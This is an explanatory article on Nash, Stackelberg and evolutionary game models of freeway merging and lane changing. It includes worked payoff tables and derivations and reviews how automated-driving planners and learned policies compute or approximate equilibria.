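# Nash equilibria in automated merging and lane changing, and how often driving policies reach them

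## Merging and lane changing as a game between drivers

A vehicle merges when it moves into a lane that other vehicles already occupy. Traffic engineers separate mandatory lane changes, which a driver's route requires, from discretionary ones, which a driver makes because the next lane offers better conditions. Joining a freeway from an on-ramp is the usual mandatory case, because the driver has to find a place in the traffic before the acceleration lane ends. Pulling out from behind a slow truck is discretionary, and a driver who finds no opening can stay behind it.

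In both merging and lane changing, one vehicle tries to enter a lane, and the driver of a vehicle already there must let it in or keep it out. In *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section*, Kita (1999) pointed out that many earlier studies considered only how through traffic affects the merging car, although through drivers often make room for it. Kita treated the encounter as a game, a situation in which the result of one person's choice depends on what somebody else chooses. Engineers now program some automated vehicles to treat merging this way. The central idea they borrow from game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither driver can gain by changing only their own.

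### One gap, two drivers

A merging vehicle may be halfway along an acceleration lane, with a target-lane vehicle slightly behind it in the nearest freeway lane, moving at about the same speed. The merging driver can move over now, in front of the target-lane vehicle, or wait for it to pass and merge behind it. The target-lane driver can yield by slowing down to widen the gap, or block by closing the gap.

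A merging driver can safely move over now only if the driver in the target lane yields. Waiting makes sense if that driver is closing the gap. If that driver has already braked to open one, waiting leaves both vehicles slowed while the merging driver runs out of ramp. The driver in the target lane has a similar problem, since yielding avoids a crash if the other vehicle moves over but only loses speed if it hangs back. Each driver's best move therefore depends on what the other will do, and both have to guess.

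Kang and Rakha (2020), in *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model*, build their merging game from nearly these choices and assume that neither driver knows the other's choice when making their own. They add an option for the merging driver, speeding up to use a gap farther forward. They leave out the through driver's option of moving to another lane, which Kita had counted as giving way, because drivers who do this generally do it upstream, before any interaction starts. In *A Stackelberg Game Theoretic Model of Lane-Merging* (Yoo and Langari, 2020), a merging driver who drops back to let one vehicle pass then has to compete with the vehicle behind it.

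An optional lane change has the same structure as a ramp merge, but the driver loses less by waiting. Each second of delay on a ramp uses up lane, while a driver waiting behind a slow truck loses only a little speed. A target-lane driver who blocks an optional lane change is therefore more likely to make the driver changing lanes give up.

### The terms of the game

The players are the decision-makers, here the two drivers or the software driving in their place. Some models have more players. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) models a forced merge as a game with nine players: the vehicle on the ramp, and the four vehicles ahead of it and four behind it in the target lane.

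An action is one thing a player can do at one moment, such as moving over or braking. A strategy is a player's complete plan for choosing actions. If each driver makes a single decision, a strategy can be just one action. If the drivers interact over several seconds, a strategy can be a whole trajectory fixed at the start, or a rule that chooses actions based on what the driver observes along the way. Such a rule is a policy. A crude example is "move over if the target-lane vehicle is twenty metres back and not speeding up, otherwise wait."

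A payoff is a number that says how good an outcome is for one driver, combining safety, speed and comfort. Many planners use an equivalent cost instead, where lower is better. Zanardi, Sessa and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad is Selfish Driving?*, split each driver's cost into a personal part, which depends only on that driver's own trajectory (comfort, progress), and a proximity part, which depends on all drivers' trajectories. The proximity part makes merging a game, because without it each driver could ignore the other. The two drivers' payoffs can also differ. Kang and Rakha describe an earlier model in which the merging driver wants to spend as little time as possible in the acceleration lane, while the target-lane driver wants to keep a steady speed.

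The game between the two vehicles at the ramp can be described by how each driver ranks the outcomes, without numerical payoffs. Suppose the merging driver most prefers to move over while the other yields, then to wait while the other closes the gap and goes past, then for both to hold back, and least prefers to move over while the other blocks. Suppose the target-lane driver also ranks the last two outcomes third and fourth, but would rather go past than yield.

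A best response is the action or plan that serves one driver best, given what the other does. The merging driver's best response is to move over if the target-lane driver yields, and to wait if that driver blocks. The target-lane driver's best response is to yield if the merging driver moves over, and to carry on and close the gap if the merging driver waits.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per driver, each a best response to the others. Write m for the merging driver's strategy, t for the target-lane driver's, and uₘ and uₜ for their payoffs. The pair (m, t) is an equilibrium if

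uₘ(m, t) ≥ uₘ(m′, t) for every alternative m′, and

uₜ(m, t) ≥ uₜ(m, t′) for every alternative t′.

Each line changes one driver's strategy and holds the other's fixed, so the condition does not cover both drivers changing at once. A driver's best-response gap is the most that driver could gain by changing strategy alone. For the merging driver, it is the largest value of uₘ(m′, t) over all m′, minus uₘ(m, t). At an equilibrium, both drivers' gaps are zero.

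Two of the four combinations at the ramp pass this test, so the game has two equilibria, which differ in who goes first. In one, the merging driver moves over and the target-lane driver yields. Waiting instead would be worse for the merging driver, and blocking instead would bring the target-lane driver the worst outcome. In the other, the merging driver waits and the target-lane driver blocks, and again neither gains by switching. When both hold back, or when one moves over and the other blocks, either driver would do better by switching.

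Both are pure equilibria, because each driver picks one action for certain. In a mixed strategy, a driver chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, showed that in equilibrium a player gives positive probability only to actions that are all equally good against the others' strategies. The merge also has a mixed equilibrium. The merging driver is willing to randomise only if moving over and waiting have the same average payoff, which depends on how often the *target-lane* driver yields. One of Nash's examples has the same structure as the merge, with two pure equilibria, each preferred by a different player, and a mixed one. Kita, in *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*, allowed for mixed strategies when modelling videotaped merges.

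Nash also proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed. His proof does not directly cover real drivers, who repeatedly choose from a continuous range of accelerations. For games that unfold over time, Yan and Liu warn that a pure equilibrium may not exist and that learning algorithms may fail to converge.

### When one driver commits first

So far neither driver moves first. In a Stackelberg game, one driver, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, responds to it. The leader chooses the m that maximises uₘ(m, r(m)), where r(m) is the follower's best response to m, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each driver treats the other's strategy as fixed. If the merging driver leads at the ramp, its best strategy is to move over, because the other driver's best response is to yield. If the target-lane driver leads, its best strategy is to block, and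 the merging driver waits. In both cases, the outcome is the equilibrium that the leader prefers.

In a Stackelberg game between drivers, it is not obvious who should lead. *HCOMC* (2025), a control framework for ramp merging on two-lane highways, makes the lane changer the leader in optional lane changes, on the grounds that it meets the traffic situation earlier than the vehicle behind it in the next lane, and that this vehicle rarely constrains its decisions. Yoo and Langari also use a Stackelberg game for ramp merges, with payoffs that depend on how aggressive each driver is. Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021), in *ALGAMES*, object that if each driver's cost depends only on that driver's own movement, a leader who plans a whole trajectory in advance can ignore the risk of collision and leave the follower to avoid it. They prefer Nash equilibria because these treat the drivers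 alike.

The vehicles also have to agree on who leads. Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, tested leader and follower controllers on one-tenth-scale cars at an intersection. With one leader and one follower, the cars crossed in order. When both cars were leaders they collided, and when both were followers they stopped. Although the test used an intersection rather than a merge, the same problem applies to any two vehicles that have not settled who leads.

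### What an equilibrium does not promise

In a Nash equilibrium, no driver can gain by changing strategy alone, but the outcome need not be safe. In the mixed equilibrium at the ramp, the merging driver sometimes moves over just as the other driver blocks, even though each driver's strategy is a best response to the other's. Even in a pure equilibrium, the safety margin depends on the payoffs. In *Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search*, Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues (2025) computed equilibria for a three-vehicle highway merge while varying the penalty for driving close to others and the priority of the merging vehicle. The equilibria ranged from an aggressive merge between the other vehicles to one they call over-cautious.

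An equilibrium can also be inefficient. Zanardi and colleagues add up all drivers' costs to get a social cost. They then calculate the price of anarchy, which is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost that any combination of trajectories could reach, so a value of 1 means no waste. The equilibria were highly efficient in the driving scenarios they simulated, so waste is possible but shouldn't be assumed. When two of the scale-model cars with Nash controllers approached the intersection symmetrically, both stopped and stayed stopped. The halt may have been an equilibrium of the short-horizon game the controllers were solving, or each car may have picked, from two equally good equilibria, the one in which it gives way. The reported behaviour fits both explanations, but the halt would be an example of an inefficient equilibrium only under the first.

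Merging at a ramp raises a question of fairness because each driver prefers a different pure equilibrium. Engle and colleagues note that a planner which selects an equilibrium by some overall objective may favour certain vehicles, giving the others a reason not to comply.

### Two kinds of driving software

A game-based planner computes an equilibrium from assumed payoffs. It estimates the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, assigns each vehicle a cost function, and searches for trajectories that are best responses to one another. The vehicle follows the first part of its own trajectory, and then the planner repeats the process with new measurements.

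The older design predicts the other vehicles' trajectories, then plans around them as if they were immovable obstacles. In dense traffic this can produce the "frozen robot" problem, in which every path looks unsafe. Le Cleac'h and colleagues show a merge onto a crowded highway where a planner without game theory slows down sharply and waits for three cars to pass, while their game-based planner, ALGAMES, merges between two of them. ALGAMES solves a three-car freeway merge in about 90 milliseconds. Some planners compute only a local equilibrium, in which no driver can do better by slightly changing their own trajectory.

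A learned policy involves no such computation on the road. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation, receives a reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its rule for choosing actions to get more reward. The reward corresponds to the payoff in a game. Yan and Liu's policy is a neural network that takes a vehicle's speed, its distance to the merging point, and the distances and relative speeds of its neighbours, and outputs an acceleration. They reward it for holding a desired speed, accelerating gently and keeping clear of other vehicles.

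Such a policy can reach an equilibrium only through training. If only one vehicle learns and the others follow fixed rules, training searches for a best response to those rules, and Yan and Liu argue that this ignores how other drivers also adapt. They train all nine vehicles together. The equilibrium condition keeps its form, except that m and t now stand for whole policies and the payoff is a driver's expected total reward over a drive.

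### Four questions about reaching an equilibrium

Published results on "reaching a Nash equilibrium" in merging address at least four different questions, and a good result on one is little evidence of good results on the others.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues test how reliably their solver works by running it on many randomised traffic scenes. The solver looks for trajectories that meet mathematical conditions every equilibrium must satisfy. Some other sets of trajectories may satisfy them too, so a successful run doesn't quite prove that the solver found an equilibrium. The test also evaluates only a computation, because the game is a model inside one vehicle's computer. The planner works out trajectories for every vehicle in the game but controls only one.

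Two cars at a ramp could each compute a correct equilibrium and still crash if the equilibria differ. For example, the merging car might move over, expecting the other car to yield, while the other car blocks, expecting the merging car to wait. Engle and colleagues tested this mismatch, and in most of their cases vehicles that followed different equilibria collided.

The best-response gap is the most a driver could gain by deviating from a trained policy. Measuring it requires holding the other vehicles' policies fixed and searching for a better policy for the remaining vehicle. A training curve that flattens out is weaker evidence of an equilibrium, because it shows only that learning has stopped making progress. Yan and Liu also report safe merges against several kinds of traffic, which are evidence of robustness, but a driver may still be able to gain by deviating from a robust policy.

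Kang and Rakha fitted their game to recordings of real freeway merges, and it predicted the drivers' decisions correctly about 86% of the time. That accuracy depends on payoffs the researchers tuned to human behaviour, and drivers could match the predictions without working out anyone's best response. Arbis and Dixit (2019) depart further from Nash equilibrium by modelling lane changing with a quantal response equilibrium, in which drivers misjudge the situation and so choose the better action more often, but not always.

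## Equilibria when each driver picks one of two actions

Each driver's ranking of the four outcomes at the ramp is enough to find the pure equilibria, but finding the mixed equilibrium requires numerical payoffs because it also depends on how much each driver gains or loses. In the table below, the merging vehicle either goes or waits, and the target-lane vehicle either keeps its speed or yields. Each cell lists the merging driver's payoff first.

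| | Target-lane vehicle keeps its speed | Target-lane vehicle yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Merging vehicle goes** | −10, −10 | 3, 1 |
| **Merging vehicle waits** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The values are illustrative. If one driver goes first and the other second, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both give way, both lose time needlessly and get 0. If neither gives way, the result is a conflict (a crash, or braking hard enough to avoid one), and each gets -10.

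### Two pure equilibria and a mixed one

Go/yield and wait/keep are both pure equilibria. At go/yield, the merging driver's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if they waited, and the target-lane driver's would fall from 1 to −10 if they kept speed. At wait/keep, the same losses apply with the drivers' positions reversed. The other two cells are not equilibria, because either driver could gain 3 by proceeding at wait/yield and 11 by giving way at go/keep.

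For the mixed equilibrium, let q be the probability that the target-lane driver keeps their speed. The merging driver's average payoff is 3(1 − q) − 10q, or 3 − 13q, from going and 1 × q + 0 × (1 − q), or q, from waiting. The two are equal in the mixed equilibrium, so 3 − 13q = q and q = 3/14, or about 21%. The target-lane driver's payoffs mirror the merging driver's, so the merging driver also goes with probability 3/14.

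Both vehicles proceed, and so conflict, in (3/14)² of encounters, or about 4.6%. Both give way in (11/14)², or 61.7%. One vehicle proceeds and the other gives way in only the remaining third. Each driver's average payoff is 3/14, or about 0.21, well below the 1 that a driver gets by giving way in a pure equilibrium. Both drivers would prefer either pure equilibrium to this one.

A heavier penalty for conflict makes the mixed equilibrium safer but slower. If the penalty is C instead of 10, each vehicle proceeds with probability 3/(4 + C). With C = 100, conflicts occur in only about one encounter in 1,200, but both vehicles give way 94% of the time.

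Suppose the ramp is running out, so that waiting is worth one point less to the merging driver whatever the other vehicle does. The merging driver's probability of going stays at 3/14, because it depends on the target-lane driver's payoffs, which have not changed. The target-lane driver's probability of keeping speed rises to 4/14, and conflicts rise to 6.1%. The mixed equilibrium therefore gives the odd prediction that a merging driver short of road is no more likely to go, while the other driver is less likely to yield.

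A mixed equilibrium can describe drivers who do not choose at random. John Harsanyi showed in 1973 that if each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways the other cannot see, each can choose for definite reasons and still look random to an observer.

### What a wider gap does

Now suppose the gap is long enough for the merging vehicle to move over without forcing the other to brake much, so that go/keep gives each driver a payoff of 2. Going is now the merging driver's dominant strategy, meaning it gives the higher payoff whatever the other driver does: 2 against 1 if the target-lane driver keeps speed, and 3 against 0 if that driver yields. Keeping speed is dominant for the target-lane driver by the same margins. Go/keep, the worst cell in the original table, is therefore the only equilibrium, pure or mixed.

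The equilibria change when x, the payoff to each driver if both proceed, rises above 1, the payoff for giving way. Below 1, the game keeps its two pure equilibria, and in the mixed equilibrium each driver proceeds with probability 3/(4 − x). That probability is 3/14 in the original game, 3/4 when x is 0, and close to 1 as x approaches 1.

The gap may also suit one driver and not the other. If go/keep gives the merging driver a payoff of 2 and the target-lane driver a payoff of −1, going is dominant for the merging driver, and the target-lane driver's best response is to yield. Go/yield is then the only equilibrium, so one driver's dominant strategy is enough to determine who goes first.

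It is unclear how often this happens on real roads. In *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Lin and Tian (2025) say that dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic, although their sample payoff matrix for a merge contains one: the vehicle's payoff is 2 or 5 if it yields and 1 or 3 if it accelerates. In *Risk appetite-enhanced game-theoretic approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour*, Wang, Wang and He (2026) checked every pair of pure actions in more than 3,000 recorded encounters at two California merges and found no encounter with more than one equilibrium under their payoffs. But they had fitted those payoffs to the recorded choices, with separate parameters for each pair of actions, so the drivers may still have faced an ambiguous situation.

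### Turning gaps, speeds and ramp length into payoffs

An automated vehicle needs payoffs for whatever gap it comes across, so researchers calculate them from positions and speeds, often using two measures. Time headway is how long the following vehicle takes to reach the leading vehicle's current position. Time-to-collision is how long until the two touch if both hold their speeds. A car five metres behind another at the same speed has a very short headway but will never hit it if neither changes speed, so neither measure is sufficient alone.

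Models differ mainly in what they include in the drivers' payoffs. Kita relied chiefly on time-to-collision. A 2007 model by Liu, Xin, Adam and Ban uses the accelerations each vehicle would need. Wang and colleagues combine time-to-collision with the travel time a driver loses compared with the fastest option. They weight safety losses more heavily than equal gains in time.

Yoo and Langari include the remaining ramp length in the payoff. A driver's payoff is the free distance ahead, up to a limit that depends on how aggressive the driver is, minus a penalty. The penalty for merging is the space needed to change lanes, plus the distance the vehicle behind would gain on the merging vehicle during a prediction time, minus the current distance between them. The penalty for staying on the ramp is the space needed to change lanes, plus the distance the merging vehicle would travel in that time,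 minus the length of lane left. For a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, with a two-second prediction time and 15 metres needed to change lanes, the penalty for staying is −45 with 100 metres of lane left, which increases the payoff, and +35 with 20 metres left. Aggressive drivers have a shorter prediction time, so they accept smaller gaps.

Kang and Rakha score the safety of each pair of vehicles using headway and time-to-collision, both divided by a safe time and then mapped to a fixed range. The safe time is three seconds, or the time left before the lane ends if that is shorter, so the same gap scores higher as the merging vehicle nears the end of the ramp. If the following vehicle is not closing in, a headway of 1.5 seconds scores about 0.27 early on the ramp and about 0.73 when the merging vehicle is one second from the end.

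Their merging driver scores "change lane" by the average safety of the gaps in front and behind, "wait" by how unsafe the gap behind is, and "overtake" by how unsafe the gap in front is. The target-lane driver scores yielding by the safety of the gap between the two vehicles, and blocking by the negative of that safety value.

Changing lanes also earns a forced-merging bonus. Kang and Rakha treat the end of the lane as a stopped car and calculate the distance x that a driver would need behind it. When r metres of the lane remain, the bonus is ((x − r)/x)², or zero if r exceeds x. With x at 80 metres, the bonus is 0.25 at 40 metres from the end and 0.56 at 20 metres.

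### A merging game replayed every half second

Kang and Rakha's game begins when the merging vehicle reaches the acceleration lane. The merging driver can change lanes, wait or overtake, and the target-lane driver can yield or block, which gives six outcomes. Kang and Rakha call change/yield, wait/block and overtake/yield cooperative, because the two drivers' actions fit together. They call change/block and wait/yield non-cooperative, and put overtake/block in neither group.

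Every half second, the simulation recalculates both drivers' payoffs and solves for a Nash equilibrium. If the solution is pure, both vehicles follow it. If it is mixed, the simulation draws each driver's action at random with the equilibrium probabilities. Each action implies an acceleration, and the vehicles move for another half second. Even after its driver decides to change lanes, the merging vehicle moves over only once the gaps in front and behind are large enough. If a different vehicle becomes the nearest one ahead or behind in the target lane, a new game starts.

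In the one-shot version, each round uses only the current payoffs. In the repeated version, drivers use a running total of the payoffs from every round so far, with the payoff from round t weighted by δᵗ⁻¹. The best-performing repeated version had δ = 1.4, so recent rounds count for more. In the fifth round, the current payoff has about 35% of the total weight. The running total keeps a brief change in speed from reversing a decision. Drivers in this version only look back, whereas game theorists usually study repeated games in which players consider how their current actions will affect later play.

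The game's equilibrium is sensible in most conditions. With freeway traffic at 80 km/h and the target-lane vehicle 10 metres behind, the equilibrium is wait/block if the merging vehicle is at least 10 km/h slower, and change/yield if it is no more than 7 km/h slower. Between 7 and 10 km/h slower, the equilibrium is change/block, and one driver has to back down. With the target-lane vehicle 20 metres behind, the equilibrium is change/yield even when the merging vehicle is 20 km/h slower.

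Kang and Rakha then simulated five merges onto a one-lane freeway with a 250-metre acceleration lane. They set up three as cooperative and two as competitive.

| Case | Freeway speed (km/h) | Merging speed (km/h) | Distance to vehicle behind (m) | Outcome with the repeated game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, cooperative | 90 | 75 | 20 | Change/yield throughout; merges ahead of the target-lane vehicle |
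| 2, cooperative | 90 | 65 | 15 | Wait/block; lets one vehicle pass, then merges ahead of the next |
| 3, cooperative | 50 | 65 | 15 | Overtake/yield; passes the vehicle ahead and merges in front of it |
| 4, competitive | 85 | 72 | 14 | Starts as change/block, becomes wait/block at the third decision; merges behind |
| 5, competitive | 90 | 75 | 7.5 | Wait/block until the other vehicle passes; merges behind |

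In the cooperative cases, the one-shot and repeated versions produced the same decisions. In Case 5, the merging vehicle ended up behind the other in both versions, but in the one-shot version the decisions first switched between two cooperative pairs of actions. Kang and Rakha consider such switches unrealistic unless another vehicle intervenes.

This is modest evidence for the repeated game. It comes from one hand-picked situation, and on 819 held-out recorded decisions the one-shot version was slightly more accurate, at 88.0% against 86.9%. Kang and Rakha note that the recordings contain few examples of some action pairs, which makes it hard to detect any advantage of the repeated game in contested merges from field data.

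A separate group later tested Kang and Rakha's repeated game under more demanding conditions. In *Performance comparison of lane-changing models for merging scenarios in traffic simulation*, Solernou, Paschalidis and colleagues (2021) compared it in one traffic simulator with the 2007 game, a 2018 game by Yu, Tseng and Langari, and a standard rule, not based on game theory, in which the merging vehicle looks for a safe gap. On a 40-metre acceleration lane in heavy traffic, the repeated game produced about 270 crashes per simulated hour, against roughly 790 for the 2018 game and 820 for the 2007 game. The gap-seeking rule produced no crashes, but it merged about 20% fewer vehicles than the repeated game.

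Solernou and colleagues attribute the differences to how the games are designed. Drivers in the 2007 game decide once and cannot correct a mistake. The 2018 game repeats, but its payoffs don't account for the end of the ramp, so a vehicle can continue to the last few metres and then merge dangerously. Kang and Rakha's game repeats, has a memory and accounts for the distance left on the ramp. On a simulated copy of a real California freeway, it produced no crashes in two of the three traffic periods and about three across 20 runs in the other.

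The crash counts partly reflect how Solernou and colleagues implemented the decisions. Merging vehicles accepted gaps of half a second or less, and a vehicle that still intended to merge when it reached the end of the lane did so even if it was dangerous. Kang and Rakha had also left out some details of how vehicles accelerate, so Solernou and colleagues had to fill them in for the re-test. Even so, Solernou and colleagues recommend combining such games with strong safety constraints.

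### A merging planner based on evolutionary game theory

Evolutionary game theory comes from biology, where it describes how behaviours spread through a population when they do better than average. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025) use it to control an automated vehicle on a ramp. They argue that human drivers are not perfectly rational and adjust to each other through repeated interaction, which an ordinary Nash calculation does not account for.

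Their merging vehicle deals with one target-lane vehicle at a time. It can yield or merge, and the other can yield or accelerate. Write yₘ and yₜ for the probabilities that the merging vehicle and the target-lane vehicle yield. Each probability then follows a replicator equation: it rises when yielding pays that driver more than proceeding and falls when yielding pays less. With the payoffs from the table at the start of this section, the equations are

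dyₘ/dt = yₘ(1 − yₘ)(11 − 14yₜ)

dyₜ/dt = yₜ(1 − yₜ)(11 − 14yₘ)

Suppose yₘ starts at 0.4 and yₜ at 0.5. Both rise at first because the payoff from a conflict is so low. yₜ, the target-lane vehicle's probability of yielding, rises faster and passes 11/14 first. From then on the merging vehicle does better by proceeding, so yₘ falls to 0 while yₜ climbs to 1, and the merging vehicle goes first. In this symmetric game, whichever vehicle starts less likely to yield goes first. The two settle at the mixed equilibrium, where both yield with probability 11/14, only if they start exactly equal, and the slightest difference then moves them away from it. *A dynamical view of different solution paradigms in two-person symmetric games* (2015) describes the same pattern for Chicken, a closely related game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

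Liu and colleagues look for an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that the dynamics return to after a small disturbance. They test only the four points where each vehicle yields or proceeds with certainty. These are enough because, as *Evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) notes, a mixed strategy can never be evolutionarily stable when the two players have different roles. A point passes if two numbers, one per driver, are both negative. In the worked game, the numbers are −3 and −11 at both go/yield and wait/keep, so those points pass. Both numbers are positive at the other two points, which fail.

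Each number is negative exactly when that driver's action gives a strictly higher payoff than the alternative, given what the other does, which is the ordinary Nash condition without ties. So in a game with two actions each, the evolutionary method finds the same pure equilibria as a Nash calculation and discards the mixed one. When two outcomes are stable, the method does not determine which one the vehicles should follow, so planners need a further rule. The theory also describes a population, but a merge involves two vehicles that may never meet again. *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps* (2026) does simulate many vehicles that adjust how often they choose each lane.

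The planner's most distinctive features are therefore its payoffs and how it updates them. Each driver's total combines travel time to the merging point, the square of the acceleration needed to get there on time, and a penalty if both vehicles proceed or both yield. Liu and colleagues call this total a payoff, but it works as a cost because all three parts grow as the outcome gets worse. A driving-style number between 0 and 1 sets how much weight goes to travel time rather than comfort, with higher numbers for more aggressive drivers.

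The planner estimates the other driver's style as a number, starting at 0.5. It uses the estimate to predict the driver's reaction and then observes the vehicle's speed. If it predicted that the driver would speed up and the driver does not, it lowers the upper limit on the style number. If it predicted yielding and the driver speeds up, it raises the lower limit. The new estimate is the midpoint of the two limits, and the process repeats until the range is narrow. This method assumes that the driver's style stays fixed during the encounter.

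In one simulated merge past five vehicles, the automated vehicle accelerated after about two seconds to test an aggressive driver. That driver sped up half a second later, so the automated vehicle revised its estimate and merged farther back, ahead of a more cautious driver. When the researchers made the tested driver cautious instead, the automated vehicle merged in front of that driver. When all five drivers were aggressive, it kept slowing down before it finally joined the freeway.

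Liu and colleagues then compared their planner with three other game-based planners in 100 tests of the first scenario. One, from *Automated Lane Merging via Game Theory and Branch Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Han and Grammatico, 2023), looks for a Nash equilibrium. Another looks for a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the third, PGame, chooses among sampled trajectories. In the table below, jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, a common measure of discomfort.

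| Measure | Evolutionary planner | Nash planner | Stackelberg planner | PGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 100 tests | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Average time-to-collision (s) | 6.22 | 4.51 | 5.85 | 5.45 |
| Average jerk (m/s³) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Highest jerk (m/s³) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 4.77 |
| Final speed of a designated freeway vehicle (m/s) | 9.12 | 8.75 | 8.41 | 7.88 |

The evolutionary planner gave the smoothest ride and disturbed freeway traffic least. Neither it nor the Nash planner had a collision, but zero collisions in 100 tests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The planners differ in their payoffs and driving-style estimates as well as in how they find an equilibrium, so the comparison does not show that evolutionary game theory caused the gains. The tests also did not measure whether the vehicles reached an equilibrium with each other. The freeway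 vehicles followed a standard car-following formula, which sets speed from the distance to the vehicle ahead and does not calculate a best response to the merging vehicle.

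## Equilibria when drivers plan whole trajectories

In a trajectory game, each driver's strategy is a plan of motion, usually a series of accelerations and steering inputs for the next few seconds. The merging driver's plan includes how hard to accelerate and when to steer across, and the target-lane driver's includes when and how hard to brake. The equilibrium condition is the same as when drivers choose only between going and waiting, but each driver now has infinitely many alternatives, so a planner can't check every cell of a payoff table.

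### Vehicles, costs and a shared constraint

The ramp merge that Le Cleac'h and colleagues use to test ALGAMES is a typical example. At each short time step, a vehicle's state is its position, heading and speed. Its driver chooses two inputs, an acceleration and a rate of turn. The vehicle dynamics equations give the next state from the current state and inputs, so a driver's sequence of inputs determines the vehicle's trajectory. Let m and t now stand for the two drivers' whole input sequences.

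Each driver has a cost, Jₘ(m, t) or Jₜ(m, t), summed over all the steps. It grows with the distance from where the driver wants to end up, the strength of the inputs, and closeness to other vehicles. There is also a collision constraint, for which Le Cleac'h and colleagues treat each vehicle as a circle of radius r and require the centres to stay at least 2r apart at every step.

The collision constraint binds both drivers. Once the target-lane driver has fixed a trajectory, the merging driver can choose only trajectories that keep clear of it, so each driver's plan limits the other's options. A solution to such a game is a generalized Nash equilibrium. The pair (m, t) must satisfy the constraint, and

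Jₘ(m, t) ≤ Jₘ(m′, t) for every m′ that satisfies the constraint given t, and

Jₜ(m, t) ≤ Jₜ(m, t′) for every t′ that satisfies the constraint given m.

The equilibrium is global if the inequalities hold for all such alternatives, and local if they hold only for alternatives close to m and t. *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach* (Zhu and Borrelli, 2022) includes this distinction in its definition. In the two-action game a crash was a possible outcome with a payoff of −10, but here no driver may choose a plan that causes one.

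A shared constraint can produce a range of equilibria. Suppose a gap is 10 metres too short. The merging driver can add *a* metres by speeding up, and the target-lane driver can add *b* metres by dropping back. Their costs are *a*²/2 and *b*²/2, and the constraint is *a* + *b* ≥ 10. If the target-lane driver adds 2 metres, the merging driver's best response is to add 8, and the best response to 8 is 2. The same holds for 5 and 5 or 9 and 1, so every split that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium. Le Cleac'h and colleagues found a similar range in simulated traffic. Starting from an equilibrium in which the cars were as close as the constraint allowed, they could gradually shift the trajectories to favour any of the three drivers, and each new set of trajectories was still an equilibrium.

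### Fixed schedules and rules that react

Game theorists call a trajectory fixed at the start an open-loop strategy, and a rule that reacts to the vehicles' current states a feedback strategy. In an open-loop equilibrium, a merging driver takes the other vehicle's trajectory as fixed, so edging over early cannot make that vehicle slow down. In a feedback equilibrium, the merging driver takes the other driver's rule as fixed, so edging over will open a gap if that rule is to brake when a neighbour drifts across. The two kinds of equilibrium can therefore differ even when the drivers' cost functions are the same.

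ALGAMES computes open-loop strategies, whereas *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) introduced iLQGames, a solver that computes feedback strategies. An open-loop planner can still react to surprises if it replans often. In a simulated three-car merge, ALGAMES updated its plan 69 times a second on average, but each new plan still relied on the assumption that the other drivers would stick to their schedules.

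### Why merging ahead and merging behind are separate equilibria

Merging ahead of a vehicle in the target lane and merging behind it can each be the best plan among similar plans, because no series of small, acceptable changes connects the two. If the merging vehicle starts with a plan to enter first and its entry point is gradually shifted back, the vehicles get closer, the proximity cost rises, and eventually they overlap. The plan becomes possible again only when the merging vehicle is entirely behind the other. Le Cleac'h and colleagues showed this by starting ALGAMES from 20 random sets of trajectories. Every run ended with either the merging car clearly first or the other car first. The test replaced the collision constraint with a cost, so a strong enough proximity cost can separate the two outcomes on its own.

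A driver at a local equilibrium may still do better with a large change of plan. Suppose a solver has the driver merge behind a vehicle in the target lane, even though that vehicle's planned trajectory leaves plenty of room ahead of it. No small change helps the merging driver, but accelerating hard and merging ahead might. If it does, the plan is a local equilibrium but not a global one. Engle and colleagues illustrate the problem with a narrow overtake, where a local solver stays behind the slower car but their global search finds a way past.

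A solver's starting guess largely determines which local equilibrium it reaches. ALGAMES usually reaches the one nearest its guess. This helps when a vehicle replans, because starting from the previous plan keeps it from switching back and forth between plans. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026) argues that a local equilibrium is enough for a traffic simulator to resolve a short conflict. It is not enough for a vehicle on the road, because another vehicle may have started from a different guess and settled on the opposite order of who goes first.

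### Iterated best response

The simplest way to compute an equilibrium is to optimize one driver's trajectory at a time. The planner starts with a guess for each vehicle's trajectory. It finds the merging driver's best response to the target-lane vehicle's trajectory, then the target-lane driver's best response to that, and repeats until neither trajectory changes. The two trajectories then form an equilibrium. However, the process may never stop. *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games* (2017) gives rock-paper-scissors as an example in which best responses cycle.

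In the 10-metre example, the process stops after one round, but the result depends on the planner's first guess. If the planner first guesses that the target-lane driver will add nothing, the merging driver adds all 10 metres, and the target-lane driver has no reason to help. If the first guess is 5 metres, each driver adds 5 metres.

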